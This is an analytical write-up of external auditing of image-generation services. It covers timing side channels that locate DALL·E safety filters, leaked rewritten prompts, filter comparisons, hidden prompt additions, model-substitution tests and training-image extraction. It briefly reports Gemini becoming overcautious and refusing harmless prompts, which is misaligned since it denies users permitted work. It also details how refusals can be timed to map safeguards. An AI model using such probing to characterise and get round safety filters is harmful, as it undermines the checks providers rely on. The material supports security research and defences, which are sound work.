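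The result is good evidence that DALL·E 2 had at least two checks and that the quicker one depended on exact spelling, as a word list would. A cache of earlier refusals could also explain the quick refusals, but it should have sped up repeated requests for the altered versions too. A small, fast classifier could produce the same timing, but the effect of the spelling makes a word list more likely.

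Much less is known about the slower check. Villa and colleagues suggest that it may have compared the prompt's CLIP embedding with those of forbidden concepts, since computing an embedding takes longer than searching a list. Many other text checks would also take longer, so the data are better evidence that this second filter existed, and of its position, than of how it worked.

Villa and colleagues published their data and a smaller version of the experiment, with five pairs and 50 requests, for others to run. They cautioned that average response times could change as OpenAI updated the models.

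### Late refusals from DALL·E 3

DALL·E 3's fastest refusal took 1.07 seconds in a sample of 4,001, while DALL·E 2's took under 0.14 seconds in a sample of 274. The contrast is more convincing because DALL·E 3's larger sample had more chances to include an unusually fast response. Villa and colleagues suggest that either DALL·E 3 rewrote the prompt before any filter checked it, or its first filter was slower.

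DALL·E 3 sometimes refused a prompt and later accepted the same one. Some researchers take this as some evidence that a filter checks the prompt after a language model has rewritten it, because the model can rewrite it differently each time and the filter may then reach different decisions. But a filter that is itself random would produce the same pattern, as would an image filter that checks a new picture each time.

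Most refusals in a set of 3,329 API requests came within five seconds. A small cluster came at about 12.5 seconds, slightly after the most common time for a successful picture. Villa and colleagues attribute these later refusals to an image filter. This is plausible because a service that checks finished pictures should refuse some requests at about the time pictures normally arrive.

If the service checked every finished picture, the check would delay accepted pictures as much as refused ones, so it would not by itself explain why the refusals in this cluster came later. The refused prompts may have taken longer to rewrite or draw, or the difference may be due to chance in a small group. A more precise test would repeat individual prompts that DALL·E 3 sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses, and compare the times of their refusals and successes. Any difference would then be less likely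 to come from the prompts.

### What ChatGPT's web client disclosed

API users could measure only the total response time, but ChatGPT's web client received more detailed information. While the language model was rewriting a prompt, OpenAI's server sent the new text to the user's browser, although the page never displayed it. Villa and colleagues found it in their own browser's network traffic. From this traffic, they could also tell how long rewriting and image generation each took, which safety errors DALL·E 3 returned, and whether a refusal came before or after image generation. An ordinary user account therefore gave them grey-box access. They reported the flaw to OpenAI on 19 October 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it three days later.

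With this information, the researchers could check whether timing alone distinguishes prompt rewriting from image generation. They sent harmless picture descriptions from a public dataset and recorded how long each stage took in 362 trials. A cutoff of 4.8 seconds separated the two stages with only five errors, all of them misclassified rewriting times. The F1 score, which combines the share of identifications that were correct with the share of cases found, was 0.99 out of 1.

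That score measures how well a cutoff of 4.8 seconds separates the two durations for harmless prompts, not how often a tester would correctly identify the filter behind a refusal. Villa and colleagues chose the cutoff on the same data they used to score it, but this probably made little difference because they had only one number to choose.

Villa and colleagues then collected 40 errors of three types. Messages about the content policy and rate limits arrived early, so they probably came from a text filter and an account check. A third message reported a general problem with DALL·E and always arrived after the 4.8-second mark. The researchers suggest that it indicated a refusal by an image filter, but a technical failure during generation could have produced a similar message at a similar time. Counting how often it appeared for harmless prompts would help distinguish these explanations,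 because technical failures should affect those prompts too.

Current services still send ambiguous error messages. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) tested whether image models refused requests for protected characters, logos and celebrities. One error code, `CONTENT_FILTERED`, could refer to the prompt, the generated picture or both. Google's Nano Banana model returned `UNKNOWN` for prompts that other models had refused on content grounds, so the study counted that code as a refusal. This was reasonable, but the count may include some technical failures.

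If a service reports the stage at which it refused a request, as OpenAI's API now optionally does, testers no longer need timing to tell whether it refused the prompt or the generated image. Timing could still help distinguish checks within the same stage, such as those by the language model and the monitor that both examine OpenAI's image requests before generation.

### Comparing filters by their disagreements

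Villa and colleagues also tested whether DALL·E 3 had inherited DALL·E 2's filters. They sent both models 84 prompts from a multilingual collection they had built by combining and translating prompts from earlier attacks on safety filters.

| | DALL·E 2 accepted | DALL·E 2 refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 accepted | 47 | 8 |
| DALL·E 3 refused | 11 | 18 |

The models agreed on 65 of the 84 prompts. If their decisions had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 47, given how often each refused. The filters therefore had something in common, which could be shared components or similar rules.

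If a filter always gives the same answer for the same text, two services that apply it to that text at the same threshold cannot disagree, so one disagreement rules out the same filter and threshold. The services could still use the same classifier with different thresholds, but then the stricter service would refuse everything the looser one refused, and all the disagreements would go in one direction. Here 11 went one way and 8 the other, which is evidence against a single score with two thresholds.

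DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts, which weakens this argument, because a filter placed after the rewriting would have received different text. To address this, Villa and colleagues took rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had turned into pictures, chose the 100 that OpenAI's moderation model scored as most harmful, and sent them to DALL·E 2, which refused 23. Unless the checks were random, DALL·E 3 could not have been applying all of DALL·E 2's checks to the rewritten text at the same threshold. But all 100 prompts had already passed DALL·E 3's filters, so the test could not find prompts that DALL·E 3 would refuse and DALL·E 2 would accept. The result is compatible with DALL·E 3 using the same text classifier at a looser threshold.

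The researchers used similar reasoning to test whether either model relied on the Moderation API, which gives developers free access to OpenAI's moderation model. They sent prompts from the same collection to the API and compared its flags with the image models' decisions.

| | Flagged by the Moderation API | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 accepted | 1 | 57 |
| DALL·E 2 refused | 14 | 12 |
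| DALL·E 3 accepted | 19 | 1,731 |
| DALL·E 3 refused | 344 | 1,308 |

DALL·E 3 also made pictures from 11 rewritten prompts that the Moderation API flagged. Villa and colleagues concluded that neither DALL·E 2 nor DALL·E 3 used the API to refuse requests. For DALL·E 2, this conclusion depends on a single prompt. The conclusion also assumes that the public API and any internal copy were the same version during the tests.

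These results don't rule out that DALL·E 3 used the Moderation API's classifier. DALL·E 3 refused 94.8% of the flagged prompts and 43.0% of the others, so its decisions were strongly related to the flags. OpenAI could have used the same classifier internally at a higher threshold and added other filters that refused the 1,308 unflagged prompts. The Moderation API's scores would test this better than its flags. If DALL·E 3 had applied this classifier to the original prompts with a fixed threshold, no accepted prompt could have scored above that threshold. Accepted prompts that scored as high as the highest-scoring refused prompts would count against that possibility.

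Comparisons between companies' products can also show which part of a request influences a filter. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested image editing systems by pairing safe and unsafe pictures with different editing instructions. Google's Gemini refused 36.2% of requests with safe pictures and 43.9% with unsafe ones, while OpenAI's GPT system refused 31.8% and 41.5%. The instruction had a much larger effect. Gemini refused 87.1% of edits with unsafe intent and GPT refused 81.6%, whether or not the picture was safe.

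Gemini also refused 14.0% of harmless edits to safe pictures on sensitive themes, and GPT refused 11.5%. Gemini's rate fell to 3.6% for pictures on neutral subjects, so the picture's content did have some influence. Two versions of Qwen, an image editing model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused almost nothing. These comparisons show more about how the products behave than about their components, because any of the refusals could have come from a chat model, a text filter or an image filter.

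### Rewriting that makes prompts milder

A service can also reduce harm without refusing, by changing the request. To measure this, Villa and colleagues used the Moderation API's scores in 11 categories of harm, such as violence and hate. They treated the scores for the original prompt as a list O and those for the rewritten prompt as a list R, and calculated

change = (|R| − |O|) / |O| × 100%,

where |O| and |R| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. They also calculated the cosine similarity between O and R, which shows whether the balance of categories stayed the same.

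The researchers tried 42 English prompts with three different introductions, and DALL·E 3 accepted 33 in total. Harm scores fell by an average of 64.46% and a median of 83.72%. In one example, the rewritten prompt kept the distressing subject but described it in gentler language and asked for an image that would inspire empathy. The similarity was 74.35%, and the harm score fell by 97.81%.

The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain. DALL·E 3 returned rewritten prompts only for requests it accepted. If it refused more of the prompts that remained harsh after rewriting, the accepted ones would show a larger reduction than rewritten prompts overall. The rewritten prompts could also be much longer than the originals, and a classifier may give the same harmful element a lower score when harmless detail surrounds it. Percentage reductions also don't show the starting score,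 so a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 counts as much as one from 0.8 to 0.4.

When a service accepts a request, it may have allowed the original prompt or replaced it with a milder one that its filters would allow. Outside testers can often tell which happened if they can see the rewritten prompt.

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) collected rewritten prompts from DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen and OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5. It also found that prompts about politics in countries such as China and Russia were refused much more often than equivalent prompts about Western countries. When the researchers tested gpt-image-1.5 in April 2026, developers could choose the language model that rewrote the prompt. A tester could therefore change that model while keeping the image model fixed, and see which differences came from rewriting.

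### Delaying refusals

Villa and colleagues propose several ways to reduce what outsiders can learn, including delaying refusals so that their timing no longer indicates which stage refused the request. The simplest version adds a random delay, but outsiders can defeat it by repeating their requests. If one filter answers later than another, its fastest responses will still be later by about the same amount. With random delays between 0 and 10 seconds, the shortest of 100 delays averages about 0.1 seconds, so a one-second gap between two filters remains easy to see.

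The loss of protection can be calculated exactly if the underlying response times are constant. A tester's advantage is the probability of naming the later filter when it is responsible, minus the probability of naming it when the earlier filter is responsible. For one response the best possible advantage is g/L, and for m independent responses it is

1 − (1 − g/L)ᵐ.

With g = 1 and L = 10, one response gives an advantage of 0.1, but 20 responses give 0.88. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports a similar requirement for caches in language model services, where average random delays had to be 9 to 16 times the timing difference to reduce the advantage from a single test to 0.1.

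Villa and colleagues instead recommend that the service randomly select a response time from the distribution for successful requests and hold each refusal until that time has passed. A word-list refusal then takes as long as a typical picture. They fitted a log-normal curve to DALL·E 2's successful response times and gamma curves to those of DALL·E 3 in the API and in ChatGPT. The largest gaps between the measured and fitted cumulative distributions were 0.063, 0.045 and 0.063, with p-values of 0.894, 0.190 and 0.108.

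These p-values mean only that the tests did not detect a mismatch. If the researchers estimated the curves from the same data, as seems likely, the standard p-values are also too high. A provider could avoid the problem by drawing delays from its own recent records instead of a fitted curve. It would still need to match each delay to the request's picture size and quality and to the current load, since a delay typical of small pictures would look unusual for a large one.

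Refusals by an image filter already take about as long as successful requests, so it would be better to send them without an added delay. If the service also drew a random delay for them and waited for whichever time was longer, 75% of these refusals would take longer than the median success, instead of 50%.

Delaying refusals to match the time it takes to generate a picture makes honest users wait longer to learn that a prompt was refused. At the 5.9% rate of mistaken refusals by OpenAI's March 2025 filters, an extra ten seconds per refusal would add almost ten minutes of waiting for every 1,000 allowed requests, and considerably more on a service that takes up to two minutes per picture. People would also take longer to correct a prompt after a mistaken refusal. A tester who can send many requests at once would lose less time. The delay also achieves little if the error message already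 names the stage that blocked the request.

*Mirage* (2026) proposes a related defence for language models that uses cached work but delays the answer until it looks like an uncached one. Sun and Xiao show that the saved computing time can still affect when other requests finish. In their experiment on an otherwise idle server, one cached prompt made all 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Against defences that disguised only the cached response, a tester who watched these other requests had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99.

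An early refusal in an image service also saves computing time, because the service never makes the picture. Other requests might then finish sooner, even if the provider delayed sending the refusal. Sun and Xiao did not test image services, and a large service spreads its work across many machines, which would make the effect harder to observe. To remove the effect completely, the provider could have to keep the machine idle for as long as the picture would have taken.

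### Caching refusals

Another proposal is to store refused prompts for a limited time and check this cache before any other filter. Repeated requests would then receive the same quick answer, which would save computing time and prevent a tester from averaging many measurements of the original filter. But the first refusal would still have its original timing unless the provider delayed it too, and a cache that stores exact text would not match a reworded request.

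Caching can also turn a random mistake into a consistent one. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses a harmless prompt 5% of the time. If 20 people send that prompt and the cache is shared, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them triggers a refusal, which the cache then returns to everyone else until the entry expires. Villa and colleagues recommend expiry dates for this reason, but a short lifetime gives testers more chances to measure the filter again. Refusals that depend on a particular generated picture are especially unsuitable for caching, because the next picture might be acceptable.

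A shared cache also creates a privacy risk. If a prompt is refused unusually fast, a user may be able to infer that someone else sent it recently. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) reported similar timing leaks from shared caches in language model services, including Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI. Sun and Xiao write that commercial providers now limit such caches to one organisation, workspace or account. An image service could limit its cache of refusals in the same way, although a tester with several accounts could then time the same prompt on each account before its refusal was cached there.

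More recent timing research on image generation has also examined caches. *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Sun, Jie and Liu, 2025) studied caches that store partly finished pictures and reuse them for similar prompts. The researchers built a replica of an Adobe design and ran it on a rented server more than 600 kilometres away. Skipping 10% of the generation steps saved 0.92 seconds with the image model FLUX and 0.48 seconds with Stable Diffusion 3. A user could detect from these differences that an earlier prompt had been similar, and entries could stay in the cache for more than 44 hours. There appears to be no comparable published study of the filters on OpenAI's newer image models.

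The experiment shows that such leaks are possible over a real network, but not that Adobe's commercial service has one. It also suggests that the time an image filter takes to refuse a request can be misleading. The design can skip up to half of the generation steps, so a filter may refuse much earlier than usual because the picture was ready sooner.

### Withholding rewritten prompts and sharing filters

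Villa and colleagues also recommend that providers send client software only the information it needs and stop returning rewritten prompts. In a chat product, the language model could still reveal a rewritten prompt that stayed in the conversation, so they suggest replacing the prompt with a placeholder after the image model has used it and restoring it only when the user asks for a variation of the picture.

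Withholding rewritten prompts would make softening harder to measure, but developers also use these prompts to find out why a picture differs from the request. Researchers would lose direct evidence of bias introduced by rewriting and would have to infer it from the pictures. OpenAI's Responses API still returned rewritten prompts in December 2026, so the company had not adopted the proposal for all developers. Removing hidden data from a web client does much less harm, because the page didn't display that data.

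Finally, Villa and colleagues propose that a company use the same filters for every image model it offers, including older ones. Differences between models would then reveal less about the filters. Some checks depend on a model's own embeddings, but they suggest that an older model could run the newer model's encoder just for filtering. Even then, the services might give different answers if only one rewrote prompts, or if they made different pictures from the same text. Shared filters would also spread any weakness to every model, and stricter checks might break applications that honest customers had built on an older one.

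Retiring old models makes the comparison impossible, and OpenAI now retires them quickly. In November 2026, it listed a minimum notice period of three months for image models and planned to shut down gpt-image-2 on 10 February 2027, less than ten months after the date of its dated version, 21 April 2026. That is about the time between Villa and colleagues' report to OpenAI and the publication of their paper.

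## Inferring hidden instructions and the model's identity from its images

Accepted requests can also reveal how a service changes prompts, even if it never returns the altered text. The image model receives the user's words and the service's additions as a single piece of text, with nothing to distinguish them. Suppose a service adds "female" to the end of some prompts, and a user enters only "a person holding a sign that says". The model then receives "a person holding a sign that says female" and may draw a woman whose sign reads FEMALE.

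### Words on signs in DALL·E 2

Users of DALL·E 2 saw signs like this in July 2022. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, published on 18 July, described a new technique to make the model's pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. The technique was applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely than before to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not publish the underlying percentages, but if 12 is the ratio between them, the earlier one was at most 8.3%. The announcement did not mention adding words to prompts.

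On the same day, Twitter user Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the incomplete prompt "a sign that spells" (Offert and Phan, *A Sign That Spells*, 2022). It returned pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding such words to some prompts. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) described similar results from Adobe researcher Richard Zhang. One of his prompts produced a Black woman holding a sign that read BLACK, and another produced a man with the caption BLACK MALE below him.

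Someone who had only compared pictures from before and after the announcement could have attributed the difference to a better sampling method or a change to what the model had learned, two possibilities that Offert and Phan mention. The signs count against both, because neither would explain why the word "female" appeared on them. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated pictures rarely contained coherent text unless it was in the prompt.

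The published examples did not rule out every other explanation. DALL·E 2 might have learned to draw these signs from photographs of demonstrations, where people hold signs with similar words. Pictures made with the same prompts before 18 July would have been a good control, as would prompts that specified the person's race and gender. Under OpenAI's stated rule, the service would have added nothing to those more specific prompts, so the words should have disappeared if the service was adding them and remained if the model had learned them from photographs. Testers would also have needed to count all their pictures, since people tend to share the striking ones.

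The signs were weaker evidence about the details. Baio's prompt did not mention a person, so OpenAI may have applied the technique more widely than its announcement suggested. It is also unclear where in the prompt the added words went. Most observers assumed that they came at the end, completing the sentence about the sign. But *Reading tea leaves*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, notes that image models often write words from the prompt into a picture without being asked to. For example, a request for a pier in Halifax could produce a pier covered in versions of the word "Halifax". A service that changed "person" to "black person" might therefore have produced some of the same signs.

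An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts about generic people by adding a race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population". Users could have estimated these weights by counting how often each word appeared on signs, but they would have needed many pictures. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least once a word that appears on 1% of signs, a tester needs 299 pictures, and more if the model doesn't always write the added word. Only OpenAI could say for certain which words were on the list, what rule it used to add them and why it chose those weights. OpenAI declined to give New Scientist access to run its own tests.

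The same test may work less well on services that rewrite the whole prompt, as the DALL·E 3 service did. The language model that rewrites the prompt can complete the unfinished sentence with invented text that suits the sign but may not resemble the model's instructions.

### Google's explanation of Gemini's images

Users of Google's Gemini assistant noticed unrequested diversity in February 2024, this time without telltale words. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported anger over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over an apparent refusal to generate images of white people. Google turned off Gemini's ability to generate images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

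Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

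The pictures alone were enough to show the first of these problems, that Gemini varied people's ethnicity in historical scenes where this made the picture inaccurate. To study the refusals, a tester would have needed repeated pairs of prompts that differed only in ethnicity. Raghavan gave "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog" as requests that Gemini should fulfil, but these also differ in occupation and setting. Dated records of the same prompts could also have shown whether refusals increased during those three weeks.

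Users could not tell from the images what Google had intended. Raghavan's statement that the company did not want to refuse pictures of any group is evidence about its intentions, but outsiders could not check it. He also confirmed that the feature used Imagen 2, which users could not have established from a few odd pictures.

Raghavan's explanation left the mechanism unclear. "Tuned" could mean that Google trained the image model differently, trained the language model that passed requests to it, or gave that language model written instructions. Any of these could have produced the same images of Vikings. The DALL·E 2 case makes hidden additions to the prompt a reasonable guess, but Raghavan's post neither confirms nor rules them out.

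### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL·E 2

Text in pictures can also lead testers to infer too much. In June 2022, Daras and Dimakis claimed in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that the nonsense words in DALL·E 2's pictures had meanings. They asked for pictures containing writing, such as two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. They then used the garbled writing as a new prompt.

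In DALL·E 2, the prompt "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. A longer phrase produced insects and other pests in about half of the pictures, and mostly other animals in the rest. When Daras and Dimakis combined the phrases for birds and pests with the word "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating insects. They suggested that the model's CLIP-based text encoder gave the bird phrase an embedding close to that of "bird".

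Daras and Dimakis called their study preliminary and acknowledged that the method did not always work, that they chose which pieces of text to try, and that reliable phrases were hard to find. Such selection can make meaningless text appear to have a meaning. If a random string had a 10% chance of producing pictures that seem to fit the original subject, someone who tried 20 strings would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that appears to work.

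Others soon reported results that did not fit a stable vocabulary. According to Vice's *Image generating AI keeps doing weird stuff we don't understand*, Benjamin Hilton found that adding "3D render" to the phrase for pests produced sea creatures and rocks. He accepted that the bird phrase worked, but thought this was either chance or because the phrase looked like an animal's scientific name. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* made a similar suggestion, noting that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the Latin name of a family of birds. DALL·E 2 split unfamiliar words into shorter fragments before processing them, so fragments shared with real names could have influenced the picture.

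DALL·E 2 also had no way to report that it did not understand a prompt. When AI Weirdness gave it "wltlttf", a string that an unrelated neural network had once produced, it still returned clear, consistent pictures. So if a nonsense phrase from one of DALL·E 2's pictures reliably produces one subject, that is not evidence that the phrase had a meaning when DALL·E 2 drew it. The same post tried text from DALL·E 2's own pictures as prompts, with mixed results. Words from a picture of tea leaves produced tea on one occasion and energy drinks or plates of food on another. The post's author guessed that the text was not entirely random, partly because some of it was mangled words from the prompt, such as "Commmals" for "common mammals".

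A test with several controls could have settled most of the dispute. To find out whether the drawn text carried information about its subject, a tester could have chosen 20 subjects in advance, collected five pieces of text for each, and used all 100 as prompts. Judges who didn't know where each piece of text came from would then have matched the resulting pictures to the 20 subjects. Guessing would give about five correct matches on average, and 11 or more only about 1% of the time if the matches were independent.

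The tester would also have needed comparison strings. Random strings of the same length would show how often nonsense seems meaningful. Shuffling the letters would show whether the spelling mattered, and leaving out text that resembled the subject's name would remove cases like "Commmals". Adding a fixed set of phrases, including "3D render", would test whether a string kept its meaning in a new context.

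*DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) also used controls of this kind. It tested how DALL·E 2 handles words with two meanings, paired its test prompts with control prompts, and reported counts out of 12 pictures. When the prompt described a bat flying over a baseball stadium, 11 of the 12 pictures showed both the animal and a baseball bat.

Researchers could have tested Daras and Dimakis's explanation directly with DALL·E 2's internal embeddings, but only OpenAI had them. OpenAI has since retired the model, so outsiders can no longer run the other controls either.

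### Inferring the type of model

Generated pictures contain patterns too faint for people to notice, and some of these depend on how the model generates its output. To identify an unknown model's type, researchers can train a classifier to distinguish many pictures made by models of two known types, then apply it to the unknown model's pictures. They use the same prompts for both known types so that the classifier can't separate them by subject matter.

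In *GPT-ImgEval*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) used this method on the image generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in March 2025. OpenAI did not yet offer it through an API, so the researchers wrote scripts that operated the ChatGPT website and opened a new window for each prompt. They considered two possible designs. In one, the model predicts a small, blurry picture and then increasingly large and sharp versions. In the other, an autoregressive model produces tokens and a diffusion model turns them into the finished picture.

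Yan and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures with a known model of each type, using prompts from a standard test of objects, colours and positions. The trained classifier consistently labelled GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion-generated. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o probably used a diffusion model for its last stage.

They found some support in one of OpenAI's own example pictures, which contained a diagram leading from tokens through a transformer and then diffusion to pixels. The web page, however, showed pictures becoming gradually sharper, which fitted the first design. Neither is strong evidence, since the diagram was part of a demonstration picture and an interface can display progress however its designers like.

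The classifier result has a more basic weakness. The 20,000 training pictures came from only two generation methods, so the classifier may have learned the peculiarities of those two systems instead of general differences between the types. It could also output only two labels, so if GPT-4o used a third design, the classifier would still have assigned its pictures to whichever training set they resembled more.

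The resemblance could also come from a component that has little to do with the model's type. Two otherwise different models can share the decoder that expands a compressed picture to full size. Enlarging or sharpening the finished picture also leaves traces. A classifier that relied on such traces would label GPT-4o as diffusion if GPT-4o's decoder or post-processing resembled that of the diffusion system in the training set.

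Yan and colleagues themselves suspected that GPT-4o enlarged its pictures after generating them. When they gave it a blurry picture and asked for it back unchanged, it returned a sharp one. They also write that a detector designed to find traces of enlargement recognised 99% of GPT-4o's pictures, but their table of results gives 78.25% for that detector, and the only figure near 99% belongs to a different one. This weakens the evidence for enlargement, but the possibility is enough to make the label uncertain.

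A better experiment would use several models of each type and test the classifier on models it had not seen in training. Running every picture through the same enlargement software would show whether the labels depended on post-processing, and an "unknown" option would mean the classifier was not forced to choose a type. Even a correct answer about GPT-4o might not apply to OpenAI's newer image models.

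### Comparing an API with a reference model

A customer may want to know whether a service runs the model it advertises, since a reseller could save money by substituting a cheaper model or a compressed version of the advertised one. The customer can check with a two-sample test, which compares outputs from the service with outputs from a trusted copy of the model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for language models. The tester sends the same prompts to the trusted copy and to the API, several times each, because both give varying answers. A function k then measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. If p and p′ are answers from the trusted copy, and q and q′ are answers from the API, the difference between the two sources is

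MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 · E[k(p, q)],

where E means the average over many pairs. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If the API runs the same model with the same settings, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and the result is close to 0. If the average similarity is 0.80 within the reference, 0.78 within the API and 0.70 between them, the result is 0.80 + 0.78 − 1.40 = 0.18.

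The tester still has to decide whether 0.18 is larger than chance would produce. One way is to pool all the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and recalculate the difference each time. If 4 of 999 random splits give a difference of at least 0.18, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005.

Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers matched. With about 10 answers for each of 20 to 25 prompts, their test had a median power, or chance of detecting a change, of 77.4% for changes such as compressing the model's weights and watermarking its text. The test detected all complete substitutions of one model for another except some between closely related Llama models, where its power was about 75%.

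In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one model offered by one company) for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. The test had a 1% false alarm rate, so one would expect fewer than one false alarm if all 31 endpoints were faithful. Each audit cost less than one dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, had co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses this connection and reports that the company did not see the results in advance.

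A failed test does not prove that the provider substituted another model, because compression, a watermark or a mistake in the settings can also change the answers. The size of the difference helps only a little in telling these cases apart, since an altered copy can differ from the original as much as another model does. For instance, Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the published weights by about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

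Such discrepancies have continued among resellers of language models. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that asks for facts a model barely knows, because different models tend to answer these questions differently. Of 28 reseller endpoints, 7 were inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer, and most of those 7 were for expensive Claude models.

### Identity tests for image services

Gao and colleagues left image models to future research, but the same formula works if k compares images, for example by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. This would detect changes in content or style but might miss a compressed version of the model that generates similar scenes, so a tester might also need to compare fine pixel patterns.

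A test of whether two services run the same model would require both to receive the same prompts and produce pictures of the same size and quality. If only one rewrites prompts, the test will detect the rewriting. If only one adds a watermark such as SynthID, a test based on pixel patterns may detect that instead. For an open model, the tester can run the published weights as a reference. For a closed model, the tester has only the developer's own API and older pictures from it. Comparisons with these can reveal a dishonest reseller or a change over time, but not whether the developer described its model accurately.

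A reseller could also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) discusses this tactic for language models, along with services that recognise test questions and answer only those with the right model. Partial substitution is hard for the two-sample test to detect. If a share m of the answers comes from another model, the difference between the averages shrinks by a factor of m. The MMD is the square of that difference, so

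MMD(partial) = m² · MMD(complete).

Replacing 10% of the answers therefore produces only 1% of the effect of replacing them all.

Judging each answer separately avoids much of this loss. *API-TAIL* (2026) does this for language models by counting answers that are unusual for the advertised model, after allowing for legitimate differences between providers. In 13 of 16 settings, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on all 26 honest endpoints.

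*Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026) uses specially chosen prompts to check whether an image service runs the model it claims to. The paper identifies only one earlier method for image models, TVN, in which the model's owner gives users a prompt for testing other companies' APIs.

Yao and Juarez (2026), in *FARE*, instead examine the pictures themselves and try to reach a decision from a single one. An auditor first collects pictures from a model that the provider has agreed to use, normally 100,000 for training and 10,000 to set the threshold. At the price in OpenAI's worked example, about 2.5 cents per picture, these would cost $2,750. The software divides each picture into squares, filters out most of the visible content, and scores how unusual the remaining pixel patterns are. It then averages the most suspicious squares:

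s(x) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_k) / k,

where a₁ to a_k are the k highest scores in picture x. If s(x) is higher than for 99% of the pictures used to set the threshold, the software rejects x.

The software learns from slightly altered versions of the approved model's pictures, not from other models' pictures. Some alterations are designed to be hard to detect, while others are blur, noise, compression or cropping. Yao and Juarez report that the software detected substitutions better than earlier methods, including switches between versions of the same model. At stricter false alarm rates of 0.5% and 0.1%, it performed worse on single pictures, but checking small batches recovered most of the loss.

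A single rejected picture is only moderate evidence of substitution. If a provider substitutes 1% of its pictures, and the software catches 90% of those but wrongly rejects 1% of the rest, fewer than half of the rejected pictures come from the substitute. The number of rejections across many pictures is more informative. If a provider substituted 10% of 200 pictures and the software caught only half of the substituted ones, it would reject about 12 pictures, compared with about 2 from an honest provider.

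Yao and Juarez assume that the provider cooperates at first by using the approved model while the auditor collects pictures. They also treat every undeclared change as a violation, so a reseller that only compressed the files could fail. A provider that controls a watermark can add it to pictures from any model, so a watermark would not replace the test. The software remained effective against the two attacks Yao and Juarez tried, which altered finished pictures to get them accepted. They did not test a provider that changed the generation process itself, for instance by training a cheaper model to imitate the approved one.

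## Recovering training images and copying a model from many outputs

A large set of generated images can reveal some of the model's training images, as well as which model made the set. Image models occasionally reproduce a training image almost unchanged, which researchers call memorisation. Other developers can also train their own models on a hosted model's outputs.

### Why a model reproduces some training pictures

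The open model Stable Diffusion 1.4 had about 890 million weights and was trained on 160 million pictures. With fewer than six weights per picture, it could not have stored them all. It was most likely to reproduce pictures that appeared many times in its training data.

The reason lies in how a diffusion model learns. Predicting the noise in a training picture amounts to predicting the clean picture underneath. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of the training pictures,

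x̂ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N,

where the weights add up to 1. A picture gets a large weight if its caption matches the prompt and if it resembles the noisy picture. A network that calculated this average exactly could produce nothing except training pictures. Real networks only approximate it, which lets them make new ones.

At the start of generation the picture is almost pure noise, so each training picture's weight in the average depends mainly on the caption. If thousands of different photographs have the caption "a cat", their average is a blur, and the random noise determines which cat emerges. But if 303 training pictures are captioned with one person's name, and 300 of them are the same portrait, that portrait makes up 99% of the average and almost every seed leads towards it.

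### Looking for the same picture across random seeds

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes et al., 2023) used this effect to find memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model is now outdated, but the study is still a useful guide to how many images such a search needs to generate.

The researchers used CLIP embeddings to find training pictures with many near-duplicates, and used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures as prompts. They generated 500 pictures for each prompt, each with a different seed, for a total of 175 million. If at least 10 of the 500 pictures were nearly identical, the researchers flagged them as a probable copy of a training picture.

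They measured the difference between two pictures a and b as

distance = √(((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a_d − b_d)²) / d),

where a₁ to a_d are the colour values of picture a on a scale from 0 to 1. When they compared generated pictures with one another, they divided each into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between matching tiles. Without this step, two unrelated pictures with large grey backgrounds could have looked like copies.

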